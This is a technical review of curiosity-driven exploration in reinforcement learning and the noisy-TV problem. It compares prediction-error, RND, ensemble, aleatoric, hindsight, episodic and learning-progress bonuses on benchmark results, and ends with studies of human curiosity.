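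The agent in their comparison that used a forward model with random features ended up going back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. When it is about to cross between the rooms, the controller's randomness determines whether the next step takes it across, and so which of two completely different pictures appears. The controller is just as random in the middle of a room, but there a repeated action moves the character only slightly. If the features of the two rooms are a distance $d$ apart and the agent has a 75% chance of crossing, the best prediction leaves an expected squared error of $0.75 \times 0.25 \times d^2$, or about $0.19\,d^2$. A 50% chance would leave $0.25\,d^2$.

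The table gives the final mean scores in three of the games that Burda and colleagues tested.

| Game | PPO without a bonus | PPO with forward-model error | PPO with RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the forward-model bonus was much worse than no bonus. The researchers saw similar behavior in Private Eye and Pitfall!. In Venture, the same bonus worked almost as well as RND, so sticky actions don't ruin prediction-error bonuses in every game. The damage seems to depend on whether the agent finds a place where a repeated action greatly changes what it sees next.

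### When random network distillation escapes

RND doesn't get stuck at the boundary because, as in the earlier coin example, its predictor is given the outcome instead of having to guess it. Once both rooms are familiar, the bonus for crossing between them fades. The same should happen with a television that has only a few fixed pictures. OpenAI went further, claiming that RND's design made it "immune to the noisy-TV problem".

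Later tests contradict that claim. The bonus for a picture fades only if the predictor has trained on that picture or on similar ones. A display with ten cells, each randomly taking one of ten colors, has ten billion possible patterns, so an agent that watched it for a million steps would almost never see the same one twice. The agent will keep getting a bonus for watching the display unless the predictor can generalise from the patterns it has seen to the rest.

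Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*. Their agents explored grid worlds with four or six rooms, where an otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. RND was not robust to this noise or to the random photographs in Mario and Space Invaders. The researchers concluded that RND remains at risk when the trap contains many new states. In Hou and colleagues' version of Mountain Car, RND's coverage fell from 45.5% to 28.0%, a smaller drop than with inverse-dynamics features. The size of this drop is uncertain because results varied widely between the five runs.

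How long random pictures keep looking new depends on how well the predictor generalises. If it learns to copy the target's output for static in general, the bonus for watching static will fade. But if it generalises too well, its error can collapse even on inputs that are really new, a problem that *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (2026) analyses mathematically. The paper proposes a target whose outputs vary on a scale that the designer chooses, which controls how different an input has to be to count as new. A designer who makes RND less sensitive so that it ignores static may therefore also make it miss new rooms.

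### How to check whether noise has captured an agent

The simplest way to check whether an agent is stuck at the television is to count the distinct places it visits and the number of times it takes each action. A stuck agent visits few places and keeps pressing the same button.

The task score is a poor substitute for these records. In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves one maze for another. Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed from gameplay videos that a curious agent with inverse-dynamics features kept driving in and out of mazes while dropping dynamite. It could not predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode. Its score rose because banks sometimes appeared right on top of the car, but the researchers found that the car crossed much less of the maze in each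 episode as the score went up. Bowling may be another case. OpenAI reported that its curious agent played the game better than agents trained directly on the score, and suspected that it was attracted to the hard-to-predict flashing of the scoreboard after a strike.

An agent can also stay in one place because it can't get any farther, like the Mario agent at the pit. To distinguish this from capture by noise, the engineer can group the recorded steps by place and action, and plot the forward model's average error against the number of visits. The error keeps falling in a learnable place but levels off well above zero at a source of noise. The plot should use the raw error, because a normalised bonus can stay level even while the error falls. If the encoder is still learning, the features should come from a frozen copy of it, so that the error doesn't change just because the features do.

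A prediction error that stays level doesn't prove that the outcome is random, because the hidden timer and the two switches also produce one. The engineer can test for such cases by training a larger model, or one that takes more past frames as input, on the same recorded steps. If the error drops, the first model lacked capacity or information. If it doesn't, the source may still follow a rule that neither model can learn, but it will trap this agent just as a random source would.

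Researchers can also test the bonus before training an agent. Mavor-Parker and colleagues used pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST. If the first digit was a 0, the second was the same image, and if the first was a 1, the second was a random digit from 2 to 9. A bonus that ignores noise should end up equal for both kinds of pair, but an ordinary squared-error bonus stayed much higher for the random pairs.

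The most direct test is to add noise on purpose, as *Curiosity-Critic* does in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Half the cells always behave the same way, and each of the others shows 200 new random bits on every visit. The best guess for each bit is 0.5, so the smallest possible prediction error, measured as Euclidean distance, is $\sqrt{200} \times 0.5 \approx 7.07$. This lets the engineer tell when the model has learned all it can about the noisy half. The researchers measured success by the model's error on the 450 predictable cells, because an agent stuck in the noisy half learns little about the predictable one.

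They also ran two versions of RND, one that received the agent's row and column and one that received the 200 bits. There are only 900 positions but about $10^{60}$ possible bit patterns, so even in the same world, the choice of input determines whether RND runs out of new inputs.

In an existing environment, the engineer should test state noise and action-triggered noise separately, since an agent can resist one and fail on the other. For the Atari games, Hou and colleagues added idle actions that trigger the noise instead of changing a useful action. Varying the number of random pictures from two to thousands would show at what number RND can no longer escape the noise. Each test should also include an agent without a curiosity bonus, run with and without the noise. If the noise lowers that agent's performance as much as the curious agent's, the cause is probably wasted steps or a hidden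 view rather than the curiosity bonus.

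## Estimating the noise and removing it from the reward

If an agent knew how much of its forward model's error came from noise, it could subtract that part and receive a bonus only for what it can still learn. But on each visit it observes only the total error. Researchers have tried to separate the two parts by comparing several models, by predicting the variance, and by working out after each step what no model could have predicted. Others have dropped prediction and reward the agent for reaching states far from those it remembers.

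### Disagreement between models

Suppose five forward models train on the coin-flip screen from the earlier example. Each ends up predicting 0.5 and is wrong by 0.5 every time, but all five make the same prediction. In a room that the agent has hardly visited, their predictions still differ. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, made this difference the bonus. With $k$ forward models $f_1, \dots, f_k$ and their average prediction $\bar f$, it is

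$$r^i_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|f_j(s_t,a_t)-\bar f(s_t,a_t)\|^2.$$

If five models predict 0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2 for a single feature, the average is 0.5 and the bonus is 0.076. The researchers used five models and gave each one different starting weights and its own random sample of the agent's experience to train on, so that the models wouldn't become copies of each other.

They also tried rewarding the variance of the models' errors, which did much worse. If the outcome is 0.5 and two models predict 0 and 1, both are off by 0.5, so this bonus is zero even though the models disagree.

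Disagreement between models about noise fades, but sometimes slowly. If each model predicts the average of the outcomes in its own sample, the variance between models after $n$ visits to the coin-flip screen is roughly $0.25/n$, which falls to 0.01 after about 25 visits. With 200 random bits on the screen, the variances add up to $50/n$, and reaching 0.01 takes about 5,000 visits. By comparison, a room's bonus that starts at 1 and halves with each visit falls below 0.01 on the eighth visit. A large display of static can therefore attract the agent long after the rooms around it have become familiar.

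In Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta's version of the earlier digit-pair test, a 0 led to another image of a 0, and the bonus fell almost to zero for both the predictable and the random pairs. In a maze with a television and a remote control, the disagreement agent outperformed one with a prediction-error bonus. The two did about equally well without the television. These agents could start anywhere in the maze, so some episodes began close to the goal. Disagreement also did better than prediction error in Atari games where the controller repeated the previous action half the time.

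Mavor-Parker and colleagues later found that disagreement withstood noise in their grid worlds but broke down in Super Mario Bros and Space Invaders when an extra action filled the screen with random photographs. In Mario, random pixels harmed it even more. The researchers suggest that, as with RND, the trap contained too many new states. This could happen because the models in the formula take the current state as input. After the agent has triggered the noise once, that input is a picture none of the models has seen, so they may disagree about what follows it.

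The models can also agree too early. *Curiosity in Hindsight* warns that large networks in an ensemble often converge on the same outputs before they have learned the environment, and the bonus then disappears. Sometimes early agreement is useful, though. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta give the example of a robot handling a bunch of keys. The keys follow ordinary mechanics, but their movements are far too complicated for the robot's forward model to predict. If all the models settle on the same poor prediction, the bonus disappears and the robot can move on.

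Because the disagreement bonus doesn't depend on what happens next, software can compute it before the agent acts and adjust the policy directly by calculus, without trial and error. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta used this to train a robot arm in front of a table of objects. After 700 interactions, the arm touched previously unseen objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for a random policy and 1% for a policy that learned from prediction error by reinforcement learning. The two trained policies differ in both bonus and learning method, so the result doesn't show how much disagreement itself contributed.

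The main drawback is that these methods require extra models. In *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the ensemble had 26.47 million parameters, ten times as many as the ICM's forward model.

### Predicting the size of the noise

A single network can estimate the noise if it has two outputs, one for the next state and one for how far that prediction is likely to be off. Mavor-Parker and colleagues call agents that use such a network aleatoric mapping agents. For each feature or pixel, the network predicts a mean $\hat\mu$ and a variance $\hat\sigma^2$, and the bonus is

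$$r^i_t = \|s_{t+1}-\hat\mu\|^2 - \lambda\sum_j \hat\sigma^2_j.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much of the predicted variance to subtract. Nobody can tell the network the true variance, so it learns both outputs from the same outcomes by minimising

$$L = \sum_j\left[\frac{(s_{t+1,j}-\hat\mu_j)^2}{\hat\sigma^2_j} + c\,\ln\hat\sigma^2_j\right].$$

Predicting a large variance makes the first term small, but the logarithm then adds a penalty. The constant $c$ sets the size of this penalty. (In Mavor-Parker and colleagues' preprint, $\eta$ stands for this $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ for this $c$.)

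It is possible to work out what the agent earns at a source of noise once training has finished. If the average squared error of a feature is $e$, the loss is lowest when $\hat\sigma^2 = e/c$. The average bonus is then

$$e - \lambda\frac{e}{c} = e\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{c}\right).$$

With $\lambda = c = 1$, the agent gets no reward from noise. If $\lambda$ is greater than $c$, noise lowers the agent's reward, and if $\lambda$ is smaller, noise still raises it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried five settings in Mario and recorded the greatest distance the agent covered, with and without the action that shows random photographs.

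| $\lambda$ | $c$ | $1-\lambda/c$ | Distance without noise | Distance with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | −19 | 598 | 641 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 616 | 715 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 725 | 814 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 568 | 516 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.8 | 1,092 | 451 |

The agent's distance fell only in the two settings where noise earns a reward under the formula. Most of the differences are small, but in the last row the distance fell by more than half.

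The formula depends on the network learning the variance correctly, which it didn't do in the grid worlds. With $\lambda = c = 1$, the number of new states the agent found dropped from 85 to 5 when noise was available. With $c = 0.1$, it dropped only from 100 to 92. The researchers explain that observations in these worlds are mostly empty, so the network tends to predict too little variance, and they lowered $c$ to make it predict more. They also replaced negative bonuses with zero in case the network overestimated the variance. An engineer who doesn't know in advance what the noise looks like may not know which $c$ to choose.

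With settings chosen for each environment, action-triggered noise hardly affected the aleatoric mapping agents in the grid worlds. In the noisy versions of Mario and Space Invaders, these agents beat RND, disagreement, inverse-dynamics features and ordinary pixel prediction. Without noise, RND and inverse-dynamics features did better, because the aleatoric mapping agents predicted raw pixels.

The method also works in a learned feature space. In Bank Heist, where unpredictable banks and dynamite trap an agent with inverse-dynamics features, adding the variance prediction to those features let the agent explore more of the maze. The pixel version instead learned not to rob banks, so the police didn't chase it and it could drive around undisturbed in very long episodes. It explored well in two of its five runs and extremely well in two others, but stopped exploring in the fifth.

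A more basic weakness is that the variance output learns the size of the error whatever its cause. In the earlier example of a lamp and two switches, a forward model that is too simple has a squared error of 0.25 even though the lamp is perfectly regular. The network would treat this error as noise, and the agent would lose interest in a lamp that a larger network could learn to predict. The same can happen in a new room if the variance output adapts to the errors faster than the mean output corrects them.

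Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may not remove exactly the noise, and that the variance estimates may be unreliable for unfamiliar data. This is a serious limitation because a curious agent is supposed to seek out unfamiliar data. The estimates also take time to learn, and an agent could spend that time watching the noisy TV. When Hou and colleagues repeated the test with pairs of digits, the bonus took about 400 steps to reach zero for both kinds of pair, and it differed between them until then.

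### Curiosity in hindsight

*Curiosity in Hindsight*, by a team at DeepMind, rewards the agent for the part of an outcome that remains unexplained in hindsight. For example, someone who bets on a six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but afterwards they can infer that the die showed a number from one to five, which made the loss certain. Someone who didn't know the rules could not make this inference.

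The idea depends on a way of writing down a random world. Any next state can be written as

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,a_t,z_{t+1}),$$

where $f$ involves no chance and $z_{t+1}$ contains all the luck. It is always possible to choose $z$ so that it is independent of the present state and the action, as a die roll is independent of the bet.

The agent doesn't observe $z$, so three networks learn to recover it and use it. After each step, a generator takes the state, the action and the next state, and outputs a value for $z$. A reconstructor then tries to reproduce the next state from the state, the action and $z$. Without another constraint, the generator could copy the next state into $z$. The reconstructor would then make no errors, even in a room the agent had never entered, and the curiosity reward would disappear.

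The condition is that $z$ must reveal nothing about the state and action that came before. A third network, the critic, checks this by trying to tell the $z$ that belongs to a given state and action from those that belong to other steps. The bonus is

$$r^i_t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\|s_{t+1}-f(s_t,a_t,z_{t+1})\|^2 + \ln\frac{p(z_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{p(z_{t+1})},$$

where $f$ is now the reconstructor and the critic estimates the last term. The generator and reconstructor train to reduce this quantity, while the policy learns to increase it.

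Suppose an agent moves among four equally common rooms with different wall colors, and every room has a screen that shows 0 or 1 at random. If the agent stays where it is, the next picture contains a predictable wall color and an unpredictable digit. If $z$ contains only the digit, its probability is 1/2 overall and 1/2 in any given room, so the last term is $\ln 1 = 0$. If $z$ copies the whole picture, its probability is 1/8 overall but 1/2 in the room with that color, so the term is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Training therefore removes the color from $z$. The reconstructor then has to learn the color from the state, and the agent earns a bonus until the reconstructor has learned it.

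The condition also explains why the generator needs a source of random numbers. Suppose the screen shows a digit only when the agent presses a button. If $z$ contained a digit after a press and nothing otherwise, it would reveal the action. The generator therefore has to output a random digit even when the agent doesn't press the button, and the reconstructor has to ignore that digit.

The researchers prove that the bonus falls to zero everywhere if the networks can represent the true functions and training finds the best solution. In practice, the agent can still earn a bonus for noise if $z$ contains too little information, or stop earning one for reaching new places if $z$ contains too much. When the critic compares $K$ candidates, its estimate cannot exceed $\ln K$, so it may understate a large leak.

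They tested hindsight by adding it to BYOL-Explore, a 2022 curiosity method that predicts its own learned features of future observations. They trained each agent three times per condition in a small maze with four obstacles, with curiosity as the only reward. When the obstacles moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got past the first two. When choosing to do nothing covered the agent's view with random pixels, it did nothing endlessly. RND coped with the moving obstacles but did badly with the pixels. With hindsight, the agent explored the whole maze in every condition, although it took slightly longer to adapt when random pixels appeared independently of its actions.

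In Bank Heist, hindsight raised the score far above BYOL-Explore's. The researchers treat this score as a measure of exploration because an agent has to rob banks and refuel to survive and reach new cities. But Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found that an agent's score there could rise as its exploration collapsed. The result is hard to interpret without a measure of how much of the maze the agent's car covered.

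Montezuma's Revenge gives clearer evidence, because the researchers counted rooms. With sticky actions and no game reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while the version with hindsight found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well. Sticky actions still lowered the hindsight version's game score by about 75%, although the number of rooms it found fell by only about 25%. The researchers point out that hindsight can keep an unreliable controller from distracting the agent but can't make the game easier to play. They also tried the ten hardest exploration games with sticky actions, and hindsight helped in most of them, but they ran each agent only once per game.

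The researchers checked whether $z$ was leaking information by training separate networks to predict the next state from different inputs. In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, predictions from $z$ alone were the worst, those from the state and action were better, and those from all three were the best. In another test, they added a strip of random gray patches to the picture, with a distribution that depended on the last action. A network given $z$ and the action could reproduce the strip well but not the rest of the scene, which is what the condition should achieve. They still conclude that some information leaks. The reconstruction error also never quite reached zero, so $z$ missed some of the noise.

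### Distance from remembered states

An episodic novelty bonus avoids the forecast altogether. The agent keeps a memory of the states it has visited in the current episode and earns more for a state that is far from them. In its simplest form, with memory $M$ and a distance $d$, the bonus is

$$r^i_t = \min_{m\in M} d(s_{t+1},m).$$

If an agent in a corridor remembers positions 0, 3 and 7 and then reaches position 5, it earns a reward of 2, the distance to the nearest remembered position. Savinov and colleagues' 2018 episodic curiosity method belongs to this family.

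The result depends on how distance is measured. In the earlier display, each of ten cells shows one of ten random colors. If distance is the number of cells that differ, then even after the agent has stored a thousand patterns, the closest one to a new pattern typically differs in about five cells. If a step along a corridor changes only one or two cells, the agent gets more reward from watching the display than from walking.

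EDT, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses this formula with temporal distance, which depends on how many steps separate two states. This is promising for handling noise because any pattern on the display can follow any other in a single step, so correct distances would make the patterns close neighbors, however different they look. This assumes that a network can learn these distances from experience and that they hold for pictures it has never seen. In Hou and colleagues' test with pairs of digits, EDT kept giving a larger bonus for the random pairs throughout. That may not be a fair test of EDT, since isolated pairs contain no paths from which to learn how far apart two states are.

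EME, a 2024 method by Wang and colleagues, multiplies the distance between two states by a factor $\zeta$, which it keeps between 1 and a fixed maximum. According to Hou and colleagues, the distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. For EME to work, this distance must be large when the agent reaches a new state and small when only the noise has changed. Replacing the game screen with a random photograph can violate that condition, and EME's score in Space Invaders fell to zero when Hou and colleagues added such noise.

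Hou and colleagues also explain that memory-based methods are most vulnerable early on, when the agent has stored too few states to tell a new place from new noise. An episodic memory starts empty in every episode, so even a good distance measure takes time to become useful.

The table compares the methods by what they have to estimate, what they add to an ordinary curious agent, and how well they performed with each kind of noise.

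| Method | What it needs to know | Added cost | Noise it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | where the models' predictions still differ for lack of data | several forward models | sticky actions, a television in a maze and action-triggered noise in grid worlds, but not random photographs or pixels in video games |
| Aleatoric mapping | the size of the noise for each state and action | a second output on the forward model | action-triggered noise, if $\lambda$ and $c$ suit the environment |
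| Curiosity in hindsight | the part of each outcome that is independent of the state and action | a generator and a critic | state noise and action-triggered noise in a small maze, and sticky actions in most of the games tested |
| EDT | how many steps separate two states, including new ones | a memory for each episode and a learned distance | neither kind reliably, with larger losses from action-triggered noise |
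| EME | a distance that noise does not enlarge | several models | neither kind reliably, with larger losses from action-triggered noise |

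## Rewarding learning instead of surprise

An agent rewarded for improving its predictions doesn't need to know how noisy its surroundings are, because practice doesn't reduce its error on pure noise. In Schmidhuber's proposal of November 1991, the bonus is the model's error before a learning step minus its error afterwards.

The table compares this bonus with the prediction-error bonus for the earlier example of a learnable room and a coin-flip screen.

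| Visit | Room, prediction error | Screen, prediction error | Room, progress | Screen, progress (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0 |

With the prediction-error bonus, the screen was the better choice whenever the corridor between rooms was longer than four steps. Watching the screen earns no progress bonus, so an agent rewarded for progress does better by walking to a new room, however long the corridor is.

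### Why progress is hard to measure

The zeros in the last column are averages over many outcomes, but on any one visit the agent sees only one. In the version of the 1991 reward that *Curiosity-Critic* describes, the agent measures both errors on that same outcome:

$$r^i_t = e(s_{t+1} \mid \theta_t) - e(s_{t+1} \mid \theta_{t+1}),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the model before the learning step and $\theta_{t+1}$ the model after it.

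Suppose the model predicts 0.5, the screen shows 1, and the learning step moves the prediction a tenth of the way, to 0.55. The squared error on that outcome falls from 0.25 to about 0.20, so the agent gets a reward of about 0.05. If the screen had shown 0, the prediction would have moved to 0.45 and the reward would have been the same. The agent has learned nothing useful, yet it keeps getting about 0.05 per visit unless the learning steps get smaller. From the fifth visit on, the reward for visiting the room is lower than that.

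Testing both versions of the model on a new outcome removes this bias but leaves a lot of random variation. If the prediction has moved to 0.55, a new 1 gives a bonus of about 0.05 and a new 0 gives about −0.05. The average is only −0.0025, so the agent would need many outcomes from the same situation to estimate it well, which is difficult in a 3D maze where it may never see exactly the same view twice.

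For agents that learn from images, this arithmetic supports the judgment of Pathak and colleagues that learning progress was impractical to measure in 2017.

### Compression progress

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) proposed measuring improvement over everything the agent has experienced, not just the latest outcome. The agent stores all its actions and observations, and a compressor looks for regularities that let it store them in fewer bits. Whenever the compressor improves, the agent earns a reward proportional to the number of bits saved.

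Suppose an agent records, at one bit per step, 1,000 steps of a lamp that repeatedly stays on for ten steps and then off for ten. Once the compressor finds the cycle, it might need only 50 bits to describe the whole record, and the agent earns a reward for the 950 bits saved. After that, the lamp offers very little further reward. A record of 1,000 coin flips still takes about 1,000 bits no matter how long the compressor works. A record of 1,000 steps in the dark shrinks to almost nothing right away and can't shrink much further. Schmidhuber concludes that white noise and darkness are both boring, although white noise is maximally surprising in the usual statistical sense and darkness is not surprising at all.

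He sees science as the same process. Newton's law of gravity can be written as a short piece of code, and it lets many observations of falling objects be stored in fewer bits. General relativity saves more bits by explaining observations that deviate from Newton's predictions.

If the agent measures progress over its whole history, one lucky outcome hardly affects the reward. Schmidhuber argues that storing this history is feasible, since by his estimate half the capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because if the agent rechecks its entire history after every step, the total work grows with the square of the number of steps. *Curiosity-Critic* points this out for a similar reward.

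### Information gain

To compute information gain, the agent gives each possible setting $\theta$ of its model a probability $p(\theta)$ before seeing some data $D$. Afterwards the probability is $p(\theta \mid D)$, and the information gain is

$$IG = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid D)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

Suppose an agent thinks a door is equally likely to be always locked or always unlocked. Trying the handle once shows which is true and gives 1 bit of information, and trying it again gives none. At the coin-flip screen, the agent might start out treating every probability of a 1 as equally likely. The first flip then gives about 0.28 bits, because it reveals a little about how the screen behaves. After 100 flips, the next one gives only about 0.007 bits. Under the surprisal bonus, by contrast, a fair flip keeps earning about 1 bit no matter how many the agent has seen.

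A large random display can still hold the agent's attention for a while. If it has 200 cells and the agent has to learn about each one separately, the agent still gains about 1.4 bits per view after 100 views, more than it gains from the door. Rewarding disagreement between models has the same weakness.

The main difficulty is that the agent must track the probability of every model it considers possible. VIME, the information-gain method in the earlier Doom comparison, does this with a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. Hou and colleagues write that such methods have strong theoretical guarantees but need a lot of computation and are hard to scale to Atari games or robotics.

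### Learning Progress Monitoring

In 2025, Hou and colleagues designed Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM) to get a similar reward from just two ordinary networks. The first, the dynamics model, is a forward model that predicts the next observation. The second, the error model, predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update.

LPM works in cycles.

1. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps. At each step, the software records the situation, the action and the logarithm of the dynamics model's mean squared error, written $\varepsilon$.
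2. The dynamics model trains on the stored observations, and the error model trains on the recorded errors, which come from the dynamics model as it was before this update.
3. On later steps, the bonus is the error model's prediction minus the updated dynamics model's actual error:

$$r^i_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $g$ is the error model, $o_t$ is the observation and $a_t$ is the action. The errors come from a queue that holds 100 entries in the maze experiments and 128 in the Atari ones. The bonus is zero until the queue is full.

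At the coin-flip screen, the squared error is 0.25 both before and after an update. The error model learns to predict the logarithm of this error, −1.39, so the bonus is zero. If an update reduces the error in the room from 0.5 to 0.25, the error model predicts −0.69 but the actual value is −1.39, so the bonus is 0.69.

LPM avoids the bias in the 1991 reward because it tests the updated model on outcomes that the model hasn't trained on. The error model also averages over many recorded outcomes, so the estimate of the old error doesn't depend on just one outcome.

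Because of the logarithm, every halving of the error earns the agent a reward of 0.69, whether the error falls from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.002 to 0.001. The reward in the room therefore stays the same as long as the error keeps halving, and ends only when the network can no longer improve.

### What the theorems establish

Hou and colleagues prove that a reward of this form is always at least the information gain divided by a positive constant $c$. They also prove that the reward is zero when the information gain is zero and, under a further condition, only then. They describe the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but a lower bound doesn't guarantee that a larger gain earns a larger reward. With $c = 1$, for example, the bound allows an experience with a gain of 1 to earn a reward of 3 while one with a gain of 2 earns only 2.

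The proofs assume that the noise is Gaussian and independent from one observation to the next, and that how well a model fits the data depends only on its mean squared error. Hou and colleagues say the problem is difficult to analyze without the Gaussian assumption, and the random photographs they use as noise in their experiments are unlikely to satisfy it. The theorems also average over all the models that the agent considered possible beforehand, while LPM averages the recorded errors of one earlier model. The theorems therefore support the idea behind LPM but don't prove that the algorithm tracks information gain.

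A further theorem is meant to show why LPM needs an error model. Under this theorem, a reward that used a single earlier model instead of an average could be negative even when the agent had gained information. But this can happen only if the earlier model fits the data better than the updated one, which is impossible if the updated model is the best-fitting one, as Hou and colleagues say it is in practice. The better argument for the error model is that single outcomes vary randomly.

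### Tests with digits, mazes and games

In the test with pairs of handwritten digits, LPM's bonus was about the same for predictable and random pairs from the start. It reached zero for both after about 150 steps, while the aleatoric mapping agents' bonus took about 400.

The agents explored a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit and received no task reward. LPM reached an average of 1,347.6 places across the noise-free version and the two noisy versions described earlier, 7.6% more than the next-best method. It led in both noisy versions, reaching 1,434.0 places with the wall of pixels and 1,340.0 with the photographs. Without noise, EDT came first with 1,276.1 places, but LPM was practically equal at about 1,269, a figure calculated from its overall average.

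LPM apparently explored more with the noisy wall than without it. There is no obvious reason for noise to help, so chance differences between runs may also explain some of the gaps between methods, even though each result averages ten runs.

In Mountain Car, LPM gave up some exploration in exchange for robustness.

| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
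| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Aleatoric mapping | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Without noise, four methods did better than LPM: the three in the table and the agent with inverse-dynamics features. With noise, LPM's lead over the disagreement method is uncertain, because it is only six points and LPM's five runs had a standard deviation of 14.6.

The Atari tests used three games, each with and without action-triggered noise. LPM had the highest score in four of the six conditions. The noise lowered LPM's score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and raised it by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM started scoring within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million. This suggests that LPM finds the first rewards sooner, but the run was far too short to compare with Burda and colleagues' RND agents, which played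 for almost 2 billion frames.

LPM takes about as much compute to run as aleatoric mapping and less than an ensemble. There is good evidence that LPM is robust to noise, but much weaker evidence that it explores better when there is no noise.

### A critic that estimates the final error

*Curiosity-Critic*, from April 2026, starts with a reward like compression progress, the total improvement in the model's predictions over everything the agent has visited. Bhaskara and Wang then simplify it so that the agent doesn't have to recheck its history.

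Suppose the error for one place is 1.0 when the agent visits it, then falls to 0.6, 0.3 and finally 0.1 as training continues. The improvements are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. They add up to 0.9, which is the error at the visit minus the error at the end, because the intermediate errors cancel. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, this works for every visit, so the agent can receive the whole amount at once. The only unknown is the error at the end of training.

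A small network called the critic estimates this final error. After each learning step, it trains to predict the error that the updated model still makes, and the bonus is

$$r^i_t = e(s_t, a_t \mid \theta_t) - \phi(s_t, a_t),$$

where $e$ is the model's error before the step and $\phi$ the critic's estimate. For a predictable place, the estimate should eventually approach zero, and for a noisy one, the average error that no model can avoid. If the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the agent earns too much there and keeps coming back, which gives the critic more data to correct its estimate.

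Averaging makes the critic's estimate steadier than one based on a single outcome, but doesn't remove the bias described earlier. The critic trains on errors for outcomes the model has just learned from, and these errors are slightly too small. With the same learning step as before, the agent would still earn about 0.05 per visit to the coin-flip screen on average. The bias seems to have been small in Bhaskara and Wang's experiment, where the critic's estimate for noisy cells came within 5% of the true value by step 400 of 35,000.

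The experiment used the grid described earlier, which is half predictable and half random bits. The agent started at the edge of the noisy half. The table gives the model's average error on the predictable cells after 35,000 steps, and the share of the last 5,000 steps that the agent spent among those cells. The errors are averages over five runs.

| Reward | Final error | Time in the predictable half |
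|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Drop in error after one step (1991) | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| RND on the random bits | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Critic, separate estimate for each cell | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Critic, neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Known noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

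The 1991 progress reward avoided the total failure of prediction error but did worse on average than random movement with no reward. Random movement did well here because the grid has no obstacles and the agent started next to the predictable half. The neural critic's final error was 21% lower than random movement's. It also learned fastest. Its error fell below 3 at step 13,400, compared with step 21,700 for RND on positions and 34,400 for the 1991 reward.

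The visit-count agent spent more time in the predictable half than the random agent did but ended with more than twice the error. Bhaskara and Wang attribute its poor result to the time it spent in the noisy half, but that can't be the full explanation. The order of the visits may also have mattered, because the model learned from one observation at a time.

The experiment shows that a learned estimate of the final error can work in a small world where the critic can learn how noisy each cell is from the agent's position. Bhaskara and Wang haven't tested it on images or compared it with LPM, ensembles or aleatoric mapping.

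### Do people follow learning progress?

LPM was partly inspired by an experiment on human curiosity. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues let 382 people choose among four guessing games. In each game, the player saw a monster and guessed which of two foods it liked. Three games had rules of increasing difficulty, and in the fourth the answer was random. After 15 rounds of each game, participants had 250 rounds to divide among the games as they liked. About half were told to learn as much as possible about all four games for a test.

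People who had these instructions spent 36.9% of their rounds on the random game, while the others spent 23.4%. An equal split among the games would have been 25%. Trying hard to learn therefore led many people to the random game, the only one that couldn't be learned.

Ten and colleagues then tested which quantities predicted each person's choices. A model that used both the recent success rate and its change over the last 15 rounds of a game fit better than a model using either one alone for 71% of those preparing for a test and 74% of the others. This is evidence that people notice their progress, but the average weight on progress was close to zero in both groups (0.06 and 0.08), with standard deviations above 0.6, so people evidently responded to it very differently.

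Of the people who mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable games, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose games with a low success rate. Because people weren't assigned to these strategies, the difference may partly reflect ability.

Other experiments find that people respond to novelty as well as learning progress. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) studied 102 children who guessed where characters were hiding. The children preferred activities that were newer and offered more learning progress. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, the same group found that similar factors guided participants as they explored environments with noisy but learnable sequences.

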